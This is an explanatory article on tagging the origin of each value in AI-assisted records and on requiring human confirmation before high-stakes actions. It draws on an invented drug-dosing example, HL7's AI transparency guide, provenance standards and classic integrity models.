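# Origin tags and human confirmation of AI-generated content in high-stakes decisions

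## What are origin tags and readiness checks, and what problem do they address?

An origin tag is a label on a single value in a record that shows whether fixed code calculated the value, an AI model wrote it, a person entered it, or it came from another system. A readiness check is a software test that runs just before an action, such as releasing a prescription, and blocks the action if a required human confirmation is missing. Versions of this pairing appear in designs for clinical software, scientific databases and systematic reviews, where AI models now draft some of the values people act on.

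Here is an invented example. A man of 70 needs a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys, so the dose depends on how well his kidneys work. The prescribing software gathers six values:

| Field | Value on screen | Origin | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 years | entered | A clerk typed it |
| Serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) | 1.0 mg/dL | imported | The laboratory's system sent it |
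| Weight | 72 kg | generated | An AI scribe wrote it after the consultation |
| Kidney clearance | 70 mL/min | computed | A formula produced it |
| History summary | One paragraph | generated | The AI scribe wrote it |
| Dose | An amount in mg | computed | A dosing rule turned the clearance into a dose |

In most software the clinician would see only the first two columns, and all six values would look equally reliable. But the man weighs 52 kg, not 72 kg. He may have mentioned an old weight, or the scribe (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note) may have misheard him. The clearance formula multiplies by body weight, so the wrong figure gives 70 mL/min instead of about 51, and the dose comes out too high. Nobody looking at the screen has much reason to doubt the weight, because 72 kg is ordinary for a 70-year-old man and the arithmetic is correct.

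### The four origins

Each row of the table is a field, which is one slot in a structured record. The six fields together make up a decision file, the set of fields that one action is based on.

A computed value comes from fixed code that gives the same output for the same inputs. A generated value comes from an AI model, whose output may be fluent but wrong. An entered value comes from a person who typed, dictated or chose it. An imported value is a copy from another system, and how that system produced it may be unknown.

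The line between computed and generated matters most here, because the two kinds of value need different checking. An engineer can test a formula once and then worry only about its inputs. A model's output needs a fresh look each time. *Three Generations of Healthcare IT* (2026), which deals with turning what clinicians say into records that software can act on, makes it a requirement that deterministic content be "computed, not generated". Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, arrives at much the same rule from investment banking: "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI that writes text.)

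Imported values get their own label because copying a value can obscure where it came from. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from the health-data standards body HL7, gives the example of a clinic that receives laboratory results as a PDF, which an AI model converts into structured records. If the creatinine value in the dosing file had been produced this way, it would appear in the next system as an ordinary laboratory result.

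The four labels do not measure accuracy. People enter wrong values too. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, report a coating thickness that someone had recorded as 319.4 metres. A value labelled "computed" may also be wrong if its inputs are bad. The clearance in the example has an "unconfirmed dependence", meaning that it derives from generated content that nobody has confirmed.

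### From draft to action

With tags in place, the work on the dosing file runs through six steps: draft, tag, review, confirm, check and act.

The scribe drafts the weight and the history summary, and the formulas run. The software has to attach the tag as it stores each value, because the origin is hard to recover later. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of human and AI-written disaster posts, found that off-the-shelf detectors working from text alone stayed near chance. A specially trained detector seemed to do much better, but much of its success came from traces of how the researchers had built the dataset. A bare "72" has no writing style to analyse. *Silent Success* (2026), an examination of a software system whose release checks passed without running, shows what can happen when data is unlabelled. One table held 124,432 rows of measurements over time. None came from observation, and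 270 of them were a synthetic curve stored under the name of a measuring instrument.

A clinician then checks the generated fields against the evidence. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system for curating data on battery ageing, shows each pending item as a row with the field, the value, the supporting passage verbatim, its origin and a confidence score. A similar row for the weight would show "72 kg" next to the relevant words of the transcript, or next to an empty space if there were none.

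Then she confirms or corrects the value. Confirmation here means that a named person accepts responsibility for a particular value. Scrolling past it does not count. The software keeps a confirmation record that identifies the exact version of the value, the time and what the person saw. *ANASSA* (2026), a proposed architecture for AI agents that work with spatial data, lists nearly the same contents: the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence viewed and the exact revision of the plan.

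*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a demonstration record of such an act in which the reviewer disagrees with the machine. The scoring rule slightly favours a sensor fault over a linkage fault in a piece of equipment. The reviewer rejects one argument for the sensor fault, adds evidence that replacing the sensor had not fixed the problem, and authorizes the linkage label. The record includes her identifier and a reason for each step she takes.

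The readiness check runs just before the pharmacy releases the drug. It passes only if every required confirmation exists and still matches the current value. If the weight has no confirmation, the prescription does not proceed. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes this arrangement for irreversible actions in general. The component that performs the action first verifies that the workflow's own record contains the required human approval, and acts only if it does.

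Existing systems include different parts of this sequence. BatteryLake includes most of it, including a final attestation that the reviewer must tick before any data leave the system. Under *ARISMA* (2026), a guideline for systematic reviews that use AI, authors should record which fields an AI model filled in, which a person entered and which someone confirmed against the source. The guideline also bars sample sizes, effect estimates and similar numbers from the synthesis until a person has confirmed them.

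### Looking complete without being grounded

Origin tags and readiness checks address a risk of AI drafting that *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) calls "a fluent but unsupported value". The paper reports a check of 372 fields from one extraction pipeline, in which 19 were wrong, all of them provenance fields. The pipeline had filled these with "mixed" by default, where the underlying papers pointed to "human" or "AI-generated". Empty fields would have been easier to notice, because "mixed" looked like an answer.

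The fullest measurement of this effect comes from emergency response, where aid agencies coordinate relief using dated, attributed documents called situation reports. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 professional reports with 261 written by language models, across five disasters: Cyclone Idai, Hurricanes Irma and Maria, the Puebla earthquake and the Kerala floods. Two DeepSeek models wrote the machine reports from samples of each day's tweets. Kumar used the professional Idai reports to list 15 kinds of information that such reports contain, including casualties, funding and access. Other language models scored each kind 0 if it was absent from a report, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if present. A report's completeness was the average of its 15 scores.

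On Idai, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.827 and the professionals 0.821. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.852), and the other three judges scored the professionals higher. Still, a machine draft based on tweets scored about as high for completeness as the work of the United Nations and the Red Cross.

For Idai, Irma and Maria, the machine drafts reproduced on average between 5.4% and 11.0% of the figures in the same day's official reports. For figures on deaths, injuries and missing people, the share was between 12.5% and 52.1%. The drafts also supplied the report's date, issuing organisation, series and authority less often than the professionals did, in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge that Kumar examined.

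Most of the figures in the drafts came from the tweets the models were given. Between 85% and 90% matched a number in that day's tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches Kumar checked by hand were genuine. The official figures were not in the tweets, so a stronger model working from the same posts could not have recovered them. I think people discussing AI error too easily overlook that a draft can be faithful to its input and still lack the facts a decision depends on.

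The study has limits that particularly affect the completeness scores. Kumar worked alone, approved the list of 15 and was the only human to check the judges, agreeing with the best of them on 91 of 100 items. The judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, which lowered the scores of the longer professional ones somewhat. When Kumar had 12 of those scored again at full length, their average rose by 0.056, roughly nine times the machine's nominal lead. No emergency workers took part. The comparison of figures is more reliable because it used neither the list nor a model as judge.

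Kumar advises reviewers to check a draft's figures, dates and sources, not its headings. The same advice applies to the dosing file, which would pass a test for empty fields because the weight is filled in. Medical scribes work from better input than tweets, but they also fill in fields that should stay empty. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found scribe notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination.

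### Watermarks, notices and logs

Several other measures also attach information about AI to content, and people often confuse them with origin tags.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) defines marking AI-generated media as embedding a signal, such as signed metadata or an imperceptible watermark, that makes the artificial origin detectable. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to add machine-readable marks of this kind. The European Commission's reasons include deception, fraud and impersonation, which threaten people who might mistake a fake for the real thing. The clinician with the dosing file has a different problem, because she may already know that a scribe was involved and still need to find out whether 72 is right. Media provenance tools do not help with that. As *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) points out about C2PA, a standard for recording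 a file's history, such tools verify where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its content is true.

A general notice that "AI was used" has the different weakness of covering too much. Printed at the top of the dosing file, it would apply equally to the scribe's weight and to a creatinine result that no model had handled. HL7's guide includes a code for such a notice, but warns that the code does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output. Developers can also attach the code to a single element of a record and add a separate entry that names the AI system and the person who verified its work. That comes close to an origin tag with a confirmation record. But the guide is meant to make AI use observable, and its general guidance does not require holding back a prescription when the verifier is missing.

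*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is sceptical of putting an "AI-generated" badge on everything, and asks whether the information changes what reviewers verify. Under EU law, according to the European Commission, AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label only if it appears without human review or editorial control. Origin tags differ from this rule because they use the label to direct the reviewer to the value.

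Logs come closest to the design because they can hold the same facts, but people use them at a different time. Penkov and Shen studied a laboratory notebook with an append-only log that recorded the time, account and operation for every write. They traced 26 hand-entered numbers across six studies. Thirteen agreed with the attached instrument files, four differed from them, and nine had no counterpart in any file. The log showed when each number was entered, but it had no links to source files and did not keep overwritten numbers.

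A better log would fix those gaps, but it still would not stop anything from going ahead. *Empty Intersection* (2026) reports a case in which provenance coverage rose to 98% but neither of the verification decisions under study changed. It also notes that PASS, an early storage system that collected provenance automatically, took seventeen steps to record a single command, none of which could make the command fail. In the dosing example, such a log would let an investigator establish that the scribe had supplied the weight, but only after the patient had taken the drug.

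### Two claims for the design

Supporters of human confirmation say that it catches errors, because a clinician who has to look at the weight of 72, with its origin and evidence beside it, will notice that the man in front of her weighs far less. They also say that it establishes who is responsible, because whatever happens, a named person accepted that value at a known time.

It is easy to confuse being responsible for a note with having read it closely. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 scribe notes, and they write that the usual reassurance about such notes is that a clinician signs every one. A signature establishes who answers for the note, but it is poor evidence that the clinician read it closely enough to find the invented examination. In *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) make the more modest claim that the clinician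 who signs the final report remains responsible for it under their proposed architecture, and they state that they tested no clinical outcomes.

Either claim could be true without the other. A colleague who glances at the screen and says "that can't be his weight" catches the error but leaves no record. If a clinician confirms all the generated fields in two seconds, the record is complete, but the patient still gets the excessive dose. The claims also need different evidence. Responsibility depends on what the record contains and how a court or regulator interprets it, while error-catching has to be tested by measuring how often reviewers spot wrong values. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* finds only "directional support" for human gates as a way to catch errors. It recommends that teams plant known failures and check whether the reviewer receives the evidence and whether a rejection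 blocks every path to the action.

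## How does a system record where each value came from?

A one-word tag is not enough. If the software tags the weight of 72 kg "generated" and keeps nothing else, the clinician knows to be suspicious but has nothing to check the number against, and nobody can tell later whether the number she saw is still the one in the file. A workable minimum for each field is seven entries: the value, its origin, the person or software responsible, the time, the inputs, the location of the evidence in the source, and a hash. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code.

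Here are two fields of the dosing file in this form. The times, version numbers and hashes are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Entry | Weight | Kidney clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 72 kg | 70 mL/min |
| Origin | generated | computed |
| Responsible | AI scribe, version 4.2 | Clearance formula, version 1.3 |
| Time | 10:42:07 | 10:42:09 |
| Inputs | Recording of the consultation | Age, creatinine and weight, each in version 1 |
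| Source location | Recording, 6 min 14 s | None (the inputs are fields in this file) |
| Hash | 7c1e… | b402… |

The clearance comes from the Cockcroft–Gault formula, a common estimate of kidney function. For a man it is:

(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

The stored inputs give 70 × 72 ÷ 72 = 70 mL/min, where the divisor 72 is a constant that matches the false weight only by coincidence. The true weight gives 70 × 52 ÷ 72, or about 51 mL/min. Anyone with the inputs can redo this calculation, but the scribe's step is harder to redo, so the source location matters more for a generated value. The clinician can go to 6 min 14 s in the recording and hear what the man said.

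The scribe's version number helps the clinic find affected data after a model or prompt turns out to be faulty. *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), a write-up of a developers' meeting by the health-software company Health Samurai, describes this need. If version 4.2 often transcribes numbers incorrectly, the clinic can look up every weight that version entered.

The texts "72", "72.0" and "72 kg" have different hashes, so the system has to put each record in a standard format before calculating its hash. A hash also shows only that something changed, not who changed it, and someone who can rewrite both the value and the hash can hide the change.

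The table does not include confirmation, which the system records separately because a clinician's approval of the weight does not change that a model wrote it.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for this kind of record, in 2013. PROV describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a document or one version of a number. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

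Named relations connect them. The weight is an entity that "was generated by" an activity, the scribe's drafting run. That run "used" the recording and "was associated with" the scribe, which "acted on behalf of" the clinic. In PROV, "was generated by" applies to every entity that any activity produces, including a weight that a nurse typed, so a system that combines PROV with origin tags can't use this relation to identify AI-generated values.

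The four origins fit into the model as follows:

| Origin | Activity | Agent | What the activity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed | Running fixed code | Software | The input fields |
| Generated | Running an AI model | Software | The recording, the prompt and any records the model received |
| Entered | Typing, dictating or choosing | A person | Often nothing on record |
| Imported | Copying from another system | Interface software | The other system's value, perhaps without its history |

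Computed and generated values look almost the same in PROV because it has a single type for software agents, which covers both a kidney formula and a language model. A system based on PROV therefore has to record the difference itself, for example by giving each activity a type.

The mapping also shows how much an origin tag leaves out. PROV can trace a value back through any number of activities, while the tag records only the most recent one, in a single word. That makes the tag easy to display, but it omits the important step if that step happened earlier.

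### Precedents from clinical trials

Drug regulators wanted records of this kind well before language models could write medical notes. *Electronic Source Data in Clinical Investigations*, a 2013 guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that every data element in an electronic trial record carry the identity of its "data originator", the date and time of entry, and the trial participant it belongs to. The originator can be a person, a computer system, a device or an instrument. A data element is the smallest unit of information about a participant, such as a single weight, so the FDA's scheme records the source of each value, as an origin tag does.

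But the recorded originator of a value may not be its original source. When a nurse copies a value from a patient's chart into the trial's electronic form, the guidance treats the nurse as the originator. If an AI scribe had written that value in the chart, the trial record would contain the nurse's name but no record of the AI.

CDISC, which sets data standards for clinical trials, has categories that come closer to the four tags. Trial sponsors send regulators a machine-readable description of their datasets in CDISC's Define-XML format. Version 2.1 gives a variable an origin type, such as "collected", "derived", "assigned" or "predecessor", and a separate source, such as the investigator or an outside vendor. "Derived" corresponds to computed. "Collected" covers much of what the dosing file calls entered or imported, depending on the source. "Predecessor" means the value comes from a variable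 in another dataset, and the description names that variable so a reader can look up its origin. There is no type for text or numbers that a model wrote.

Define-XML normally describes a whole variable, such as the body weights of all participants, or a defined subset of its values. This is efficient if every weight in a trial arrives the same way. It would fail in a clinic where a nurse types one patient's weight and a scribe writes the next, so the dosing file needs a tag on each value.

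### Three current vocabularies

HL7's guide on AI transparency builds on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's format for exchanging health records. FHIR calls each item in a record, such as a laboratory result or a diagnostic report, a "resource". The latest text of the guide has two layers, and the lighter one is a label, the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". A system that follows the guide must put this label on every resource that AI produced or altered, even if AI touched only one element. Developers can mark the element as well. In one of HL7's examples, a diagnostic report has the element mark only on its conclusion and the matching code, so a reviewer can see that AI supplied only the interpretation.

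The heavier layer is a separate resource called Provenance, which has much the same structure as PROV. It points to the values it describes and can name the AI system and its version, the prompt, the records the model received and a human who verified the result. In another example, AI drafts a prior authorization decision, which determines in advance whether a health plan will pay for a treatment. A human reviewer verifies the draft before release, and the Provenance resource lists the AI, the reviewer and the original request. At the meeting that Health Samurai wrote up, Sam Schifman, an engineer who works on the guide, argued that pointers to the location of evidence in the source also belong in this layer. Otherwise, he said, they would bloat the clinical record for users who may not need them.

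The guide is less helpful for distinguishing computed values from generated ones. HL7's *ValueSet ProvenanceVS* includes clinical decision support, machine learning and "algorithm" as examples of AI in its definition of AIAST. Taken literally, that definition would put the label on the clearance and the dose as well as the weight, and the clinician could no longer tell which values came from the formula and which from the scribe. HL7's change log lists a request to clarify what counts as AI so that developers apply the guide consistently.

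Malte Sussdorff, a developer, told the same meeting that his implementation of the guide was live in two German practices with about ten doctors. Speech recognition produces a text, another step replaces identifying details, a language model suggests records, and a doctor approves them before the software saves them with their Provenance. He was also building a display that puts an "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field and opens the full history when a doctor clicks on it. This is the developer's own account, and it shows that ordinary clinic software can store the data, but it is not evidence that the doctors catch more errors.

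Kuklev (2026), in *A Building as a Repository*, describes a vocabulary from a very different field. KIR is a language in which AI agents write models of buildings, which design software such as Revit then constructs. An agent that adds a wall often leaves out some of its properties, and something else has to supply them. KIR records which of five sources supplied each field:

- **Explicit:** the author wrote the value.
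- **Macro-derived:** the value came from expanding a shorthand instruction, such as one that repeats a storey.
- **Envelope default:** the value came from the general settings of that particular program.
- **Registry default:** the value came from the language's built-in settings.
- **Compiler-derived:** the compiler, which translates KIR for the design software, worked the value out.

How a system records origins matters because a few instructions can produce many values. In Kuklev's example of a 60-storey tower, six operations written in shorthand expand into 840, and each resulting column has a record of which properties came from the shorthand and which from defaults.

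In one test, Kuklev compared two versions of the same wall. In one the height was missing and KIR filled in its default of 3,000 mm, and in the other the author wrote 3,000. The construction code was identical to the last byte, yet the two plans had different hashes, because KIR includes the origin in the data it hashes. The dosing software should do the same. If someone changed the weight's tag from "generated" to "entered" without changing the 72, the hash would change only if it covered the tag as well as the value.

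AI agents write KIR programs and a human reviews and signs the result, so a value labeled "explicit" was not necessarily chosen by a person. Most explicit values would count as "generated" in the dosing file. KIR's other labels roughly divide up what the dosing file calls "computed." This suits buildings, where silent defaults are a major worry, but it would not help a clinician tell a nurse's entry from a scribe's.

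A value can also be implausible even when its recorded origin is accurate. When Kuklev ran 42 test programs, most of them with deliberate irregularities, KIR read a wall height of 3.0 as three millimetres and accepted it, although the value was almost certainly meant in metres. Kuklev has not yet compared agents that use KIR with agents that write construction code directly, so KIR's benefit to the people who sign off on buildings is unknown.

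*ARISMA*, the guideline for systematic reviews, has a simpler scheme with three categories: filled in by AI, entered by a person, and confirmed against the source. These overlap, since a reviewer can confirm a sample size that a model filled in. If software allowed only one category per field, confirming the number would erase the record that a model had filled it in. Origin and confirmation therefore need separate entries.

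Unlike the other vocabularies, the guideline also sorts fields by the harm an error could do. Country and study design are descriptive fields, while themes and mechanisms are interpretive. Sample sizes, effect estimates and other numbers that feed into the results are critical fields, which get the strictest treatment partly because models extract them poorly. ARISMA cites an evaluation of AI extraction from randomised trials in which accuracy on items such as means and standard deviations was as low as 24% to 56%, depending on the model and the variable. In the dosing file, the weight would be a critical field, even though it is much shorter and looks much simpler than the history summary. The guideline's developers consulted 21 researchers and information specialists to improve the draft, but did not test whether the scheme reduces errors.

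### HL7's combined code

HL7 itself at first went some way towards merging origin and confirmation. HL7's *Added Provenance Codes* (2025), part of a draft from 11 August 2025, already contained experimental codes that could accompany or replace AIAST. The version that HL7 put to ballot in early 2026 defined three of them:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AIRPT | An AI system reported the content |
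| CLINAST_AIRPT | A clinician reviewed and asserted content that an AI system originally reported |
| AIAST_CLINRPT | An AI system asserted content based on what a clinician reported |

CLINAST_AIRPT records both an origin and a confirmation in a single code. According to HL7's ballot text, people in the discussions had thought a few more codes might be useful, since AIAST does not cover clinician review. HL7 called the additional codes an experiment and intended to propose the successful ones for its permanent terminology. A July 2026 draft adds a reason to want this information, which is that users may be able to rely on AI results with less scrutiny if a human has verified them. With the combined code, a pharmacy's software could have read from the label that a human had verified the result, without searching for a Provenance resource.

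The codes were still in the draft of 23 July. By 1 November, HL7's change log listed their removal in three entries, one of them specifically about AIRPT. The log contains only ticket titles, without reasons for the removal, and the account of the August meeting does not mention these codes.

A likely explanation comes from the related debate over whether the AIAST label should be compulsory. In July HL7 strongly recommended the label but did not require it, because labels might have adverse effects in some uses. In August John Moehrke, a security specialist presenting the guide, called for a requirement. Without one, he said, receiving systems would always have to search for Provenance to find out whether AI was involved. Almost all responses on HL7's discussion forum supported him, and the November text makes the label mandatory. Under that text, the label shows only that AI took part,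 and Provenance records how it took part and who oversaw it. After this division, label codes that also described human review no longer had an obvious place. This explanation is inferred from the timing and the final text, and HL7 has not given it as a reason in its log.

The combined code also contained no reviewer's name, time or version of the value. If a clinician approved the 72 and someone later changed it to 62, the code could remain and make the new number look approved. The set of codes would also have had to keep growing. For example, none of the three codes describes the path of the weight in the dosing file, which passed from a patient to a speech recogniser, then to a language model and finally to a clinician. One of HL7's drafts displayed an existing code for "clinician asserted" as "clinician asserted from AI Reported", so software that knew only the code's general meaning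 would have missed the AI part.

So the removal was probably right, but a system can now follow the guide fully and store nothing about whether a clinician ever looked at the weight, because that information belongs to the optional layer. A hospital that wants a readiness check has to make Provenance compulsory itself, which the guide allows. It should also be careful about the role it gives the reviewer. The July draft suggested recording a human checker as another author, whereas HL7's worked example lists the AI system as author and the human as verifier. The worked example is better, since a clinician who accepts a weight has not written it.

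The guide was close to publication in late November 2026 but not yet official. HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026), an automated report from 18 November, shows that there was no current published version and that version 1.0.0 had been prepared for release as "STU 1", HL7's term for a first standard for trial use. A copy of the guide from 22 November still had a notice that it was not an authorized publication.

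### Mixed authorship and generated imports

Four labels work best on a field like weight, where a single source supplies the whole value. Paragraphs are harder to label, as they were before AI scribes. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (Wang, Khanna and Najafi, 2017) analyzed 23,630 notes by 460 clinicians at a San Francisco hospital whose software tracked where each piece of text came from. In a typical note, clinicians had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the software had imported the other 36% from elsewhere in the record. If a system had tagged such a note "entered" because a doctor filed it, the tag would have been right only for the 18% that was typed.

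The history summary in the dosing file has the same problem, with one more source. The scribe drafts it, and the clinician rewrites one sentence and pastes in another from last year's letter, so neither "generated" nor "entered" is correct for the whole paragraph. HL7 ran into this too. In the ballot version, a label on a resource meant that AI had influenced the whole resource. In the November version, it means that AI produced or altered at least part of it. The newer meaning is safer as a warning, but it doesn't distinguish a report with one AI-written phrase from a report written entirely by AI.

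Finer tags would solve this, and the San Francisco study shows that software can track the source of text within a note. But a paragraph in several colours is tiring to read, and a clinician who changes one word of a false sentence would make part of it look like her own. It is often better to move important facts from the paragraph into their own fields. For example, if the summary mentions an allergy that affects the dose, the allergy needs its own field and tag.

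An "imported" tag can be correct and still hide the use of AI. A system that receives a result from the AI-converted laboratory PDF in HL7's example would correctly tag it as imported. The AIAST label could travel with the result, but only if the clinic that converted the PDF applied it and every system along the way preserved it. If the sender does not follow the guide, the receiver cannot tell from a missing label whether AI was used.

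HL7's own example file shows why the hidden step matters. The HL7 validator's automated report of 18 November warns about the file's result for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The test code is for a mass concentration but the unit is a percentage, so, according to the report, one of them must be wrong. If the result carried only an "imported" tag, a reader would have no particular reason to look for a conversion error.

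A single tag can likewise hide several AI steps in a row. Moehrke acknowledged in August that the guide did not address such chains. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, noted that a phone call that fills in a form would need three Provenance records: one for transcribing the call, one for extracting the facts and one for filling in the form. Sussdorff's team already does something like this by saving the transcript as a separate resource with its own history. In the dosing example, an investigator could then tell whether the speech recogniser had transcribed "fifty-two" as "seventy-two" or the language model had picked up an old weight that the man had mentioned. The weight is tagged "generated" in both cases, but the clinic would have to fix different software in each.

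When a system imports a value, it can record both how the value arrived and how the sender says it was produced. The second field has to allow "unknown". The creatinine value in the dosing file would then be labeled "imported, origin unknown" until the laboratory supplied its origin.

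## What happens to the tag when a value is edited, copied or used in a calculation?

Suppose the normal dose in the dosing file is 100 mg, and the dosing rule halves it for anyone with a kidney clearance below 60 mL/min. The scribe's weight of 72 kg gives a clearance of 70, so the software proposes 100 mg. The man's real weight of 52 kg gives about 51, which calls for 50 mg, so he gets double the right dose even though the code works correctly. The "computed" tags on the clearance and the dose are also accurate, because fixed code produced both values.

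A "computed" tag on its own is therefore misleading. A clinician who has learned to trust computed values and check generated ones would read the history summary carefully and skip the dose. She also can't tell from the dose whether the weight is wrong. For a man of this age and creatinine level, the clearance passes 60 at a weight of about 61.7 kg, so if the scribe had written 58 kg, the dose would have been right even though the weight was wrong.

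### The propagation rule

The remedy is to store both a derived value's own origin and whether it depends on any generated field that no one has confirmed. The clearance stays tagged "computed", with a note that it depends on an unconfirmed weight. The dose is calculated from the clearance, so it gets the same note.

Software can work this out from the inputs it stores with each field. Let U(x) be the set of unconfirmed generated fields behind a field x. Then:

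U(x) = everything in U(i) for each input i of x, plus x itself if x is generated and nobody has confirmed its current version

The weight is generated and unconfirmed, so U(weight) = {weight}. The clearance is calculated from the weight, and the dose from the clearance, so U(clearance) and U(dose) are also {weight}. The history summary is unconfirmed too, but it is not in U(dose) because the dose does not use it. A set is more useful than a yes-or-no warning because it shows the clinician which field to open.

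| What happens | Weight | Clearance | Dose | U(dose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe drafts the weight | 72 kg, generated | 70 mL/min | 100 mg | Weight |
| The clinician types the true weight | 52 kg, entered | 51 mL/min | 50 mg | Empty |
| She confirms the false weight instead | 72 kg, generated and confirmed | 70 mL/min | 100 mg | Empty |

The rule tracks only whether a person has accepted responsibility for the inputs. As the last row shows, a person can accept an input that is wrong.

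The list of inputs has to include values that affect a calculation only by deciding which result or rule applies. The dose is either 100 mg or 50 mg, and neither number is calculated from the weight. Software that tracked only copying and multiplication would miss the weight's effect on the dose, which comes through the test "if the clearance is below 60". *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives a security example with the same structure. A service releases new data only if the time stated in a request is past an embargo. A requester who can set that time controls the release, although the time is not part of the data. Likewise, if the software chose between two dosing rules according to whether the history summary mentioned dialysis, the summary would belong in U(dose).

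### Earlier models from computer security

In the 1970s, security researchers had much the same problem with untrusted programs as the dosing file has with its AI scribe. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. It mainly concerns deliberate sabotage, but the same calculations with integrity levels also work for honest mistakes.

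One of its policies comes very close to unconfirmed dependence. Every program and data item has a "current corruption level". When a program reads an item, the program's level drops to the lower of its own level and the item's. When it writes an item, the item's level drops in the same way. If the weight has a low level and everything else has a high one, the formula's level drops to low when it reads the weight. The clearance it writes then has a low level, and so does the dose calculated from it.

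These levels, however, never rise. If the clinician replaced 72 with 52, the clearance's level would stay low, because the lower of "low" and "high" is "low". The formula's level would also stay low, so one generated weight in the morning would give every patient's clearance a low level until someone restarted the program. Dosing software has to track each calculation separately, and MITRE notes that a detailed analysis of the computation could refine the levels. The scheme has no direct equivalent of human confirmation. The closest is creating a new item with a higher level, roughly as the software does when it stores a correction as a new version.

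The policy now usually called the Biba model is stricter. It forbids a program from reading anything below its own level, so the formula could not use the weight until someone had confirmed it. This would prevent a misleading dose from appearing, but it would also leave the clinician without a provisional dose to look at.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) modeled their rules on business practice, where companies constantly take in outside data and some of it has to become trusted. Unverified data can become trusted only through a certified procedure, which must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The rules also restrict which users may run which procedures on which data.

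Confirmation fits most of this model. The confirmation screen is the procedure, and the weight goes in unverified and comes out confirmed, corrected or rejected. But the procedure must also be certified, meaning that someone has checked in advance that it handles any input properly. A hospital can check that the screen shows the right part of the transcript, identifies the clinician and stores the exact version she saw, but it cannot certify that she will reject every wrong weight.

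The third model comes from research on information flow, which studies how programming languages can control where data goes and what it affects. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Askarov and Myers explain that languages need this exception because a complete ban on untrusted influence would rule out many programs that people consider secure. A program can also check a value before endorsing it. In the embargo example, the service could let requesters choose any time in the past.

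A similar check in the dosing software might accept any adult weight between 30 and 200 kg. It would reject 720 kg but accept an incorrect 72 kg. The code can test whether a weight is plausible, but someone has to check the man or the evidence to find out whether it is his. Of the three models, endorsement best describes confirmation, which is an explicit act that raises the standing of one value at one point but does not make the value true.

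"Transparent endorsement" forbids endorsing a value that its supplier could not have read. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) gives the example of a bid that Bob supplies without being able to see what is in it. The rule restricts the supplier, which in the dosing file is the scribe, so a clinician who confirmed 72 kg without looking at it would not break the rule. Dosing software therefore needs its own rule that the person confirming has seen the value and the evidence.

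### Edits, copies and rewrites

Calculations are the easy case, because the software knows exactly what went into them. Edited and copied text leaves more room for choice.

If the scribe's summary states that the man "has no history of kidney disease" and the clinician changes "no" to "a", neither "entered" nor "generated" alone describes the result. A "mixed" tag would apply to almost every edited note, so readers would learn very little from it.

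The best option is usually to keep "generated" as the paragraph's origin, store her edit as a separate layer under her name, and ask her to confirm the paragraph as it now reads. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) describes a research archive where every transcript, translation or tag is a separate layer linked to its source, and the researchers never delete the original data. If the dosing file worked the same way, an investigator could still find the scribe's "no".

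The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much someone checked. A one-word change can reverse a diagnosis, and a clinician may correct a spelling mistake but miss the false sentence next to it. Single values are simpler because an edit replaces the whole value. When the clinician types 52 over the scribe's 72, the new value is tagged "entered".

Next, another doctor pastes the summary into a referral letter. An ordinary paste carries only the words, so the letter's software would probably tag them "entered". The paste could instead carry the origin and a link to the source version, or the software could mark text from outside the system as "origin unknown". If the software blocked paste altogether, people would retype the text and the tag would still be lost.

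It is harder to decide whether a copied value should keep its confirmation. A clinician who confirmed a patient's weight in March did not confirm that it would still be correct in September. But if every copy needs a new confirmation, doctors will confirm the same allergy in five places, probably with less care each time. The letter could display the original field instead of a copy, so that one confirmation covers both and any correction appears in both. This works for a date of birth but works badly for a weight, which changes over time. If the letter does contain a copy, the copy should keep the origin tag, but the confirmation should apply only to the version the clinician saw.

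A model may also rewrite something a person has already confirmed. For example, it might shorten "rash after penicillin as a child, later tests negative" to "rash after penicillin as a child". Every remaining word comes from the confirmed version, but the meaning has changed, so the shortened text is a new generated value and needs a new confirmation. Software can make confirming it easier by highlighting the difference, or by letting the model only propose a new version while the confirmed one stays in force. Routine changes such as converting kilograms to pounds are better left to fixed code, because the result is then a computed value with a confirmed input and nobody has to check it again.

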